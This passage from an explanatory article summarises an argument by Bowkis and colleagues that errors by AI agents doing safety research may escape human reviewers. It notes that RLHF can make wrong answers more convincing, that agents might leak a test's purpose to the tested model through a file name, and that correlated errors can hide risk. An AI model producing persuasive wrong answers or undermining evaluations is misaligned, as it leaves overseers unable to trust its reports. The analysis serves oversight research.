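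People also make mistakes in such judgements, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, which is how RLHF made wrong answers more convincing in the experiments on long passages. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the test is about.

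Agents with the same parameters and training are also likely to make the same errors. Suppose three agents each conduct a study, and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance can be as high as 10%. A reviewer who treats the studies as independent could then underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, even if the uncertainty reported in each study is correct.

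In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a wrong safety judgement could lead to the release of a dangerous system before that happens. They don't estimate how likely this is, and their argument applies much less to work with a trustworthy score. But someone still has to decide whether a score measures the right thing. The PGR of 0.97 looked like a nearly complete solution, and the researchers needed labels to find out how poorly one of the leading methods transferred.

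Bowkis and colleagues see two main approaches. Developers could break hard judgements into parts that people can check, although someone would still have to combine the parts correctly. They could also train agents on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't. The probes trained on easy examples show why this second approach is risky, since researchers needed true labels to find out which Llama model the probes worked well with.
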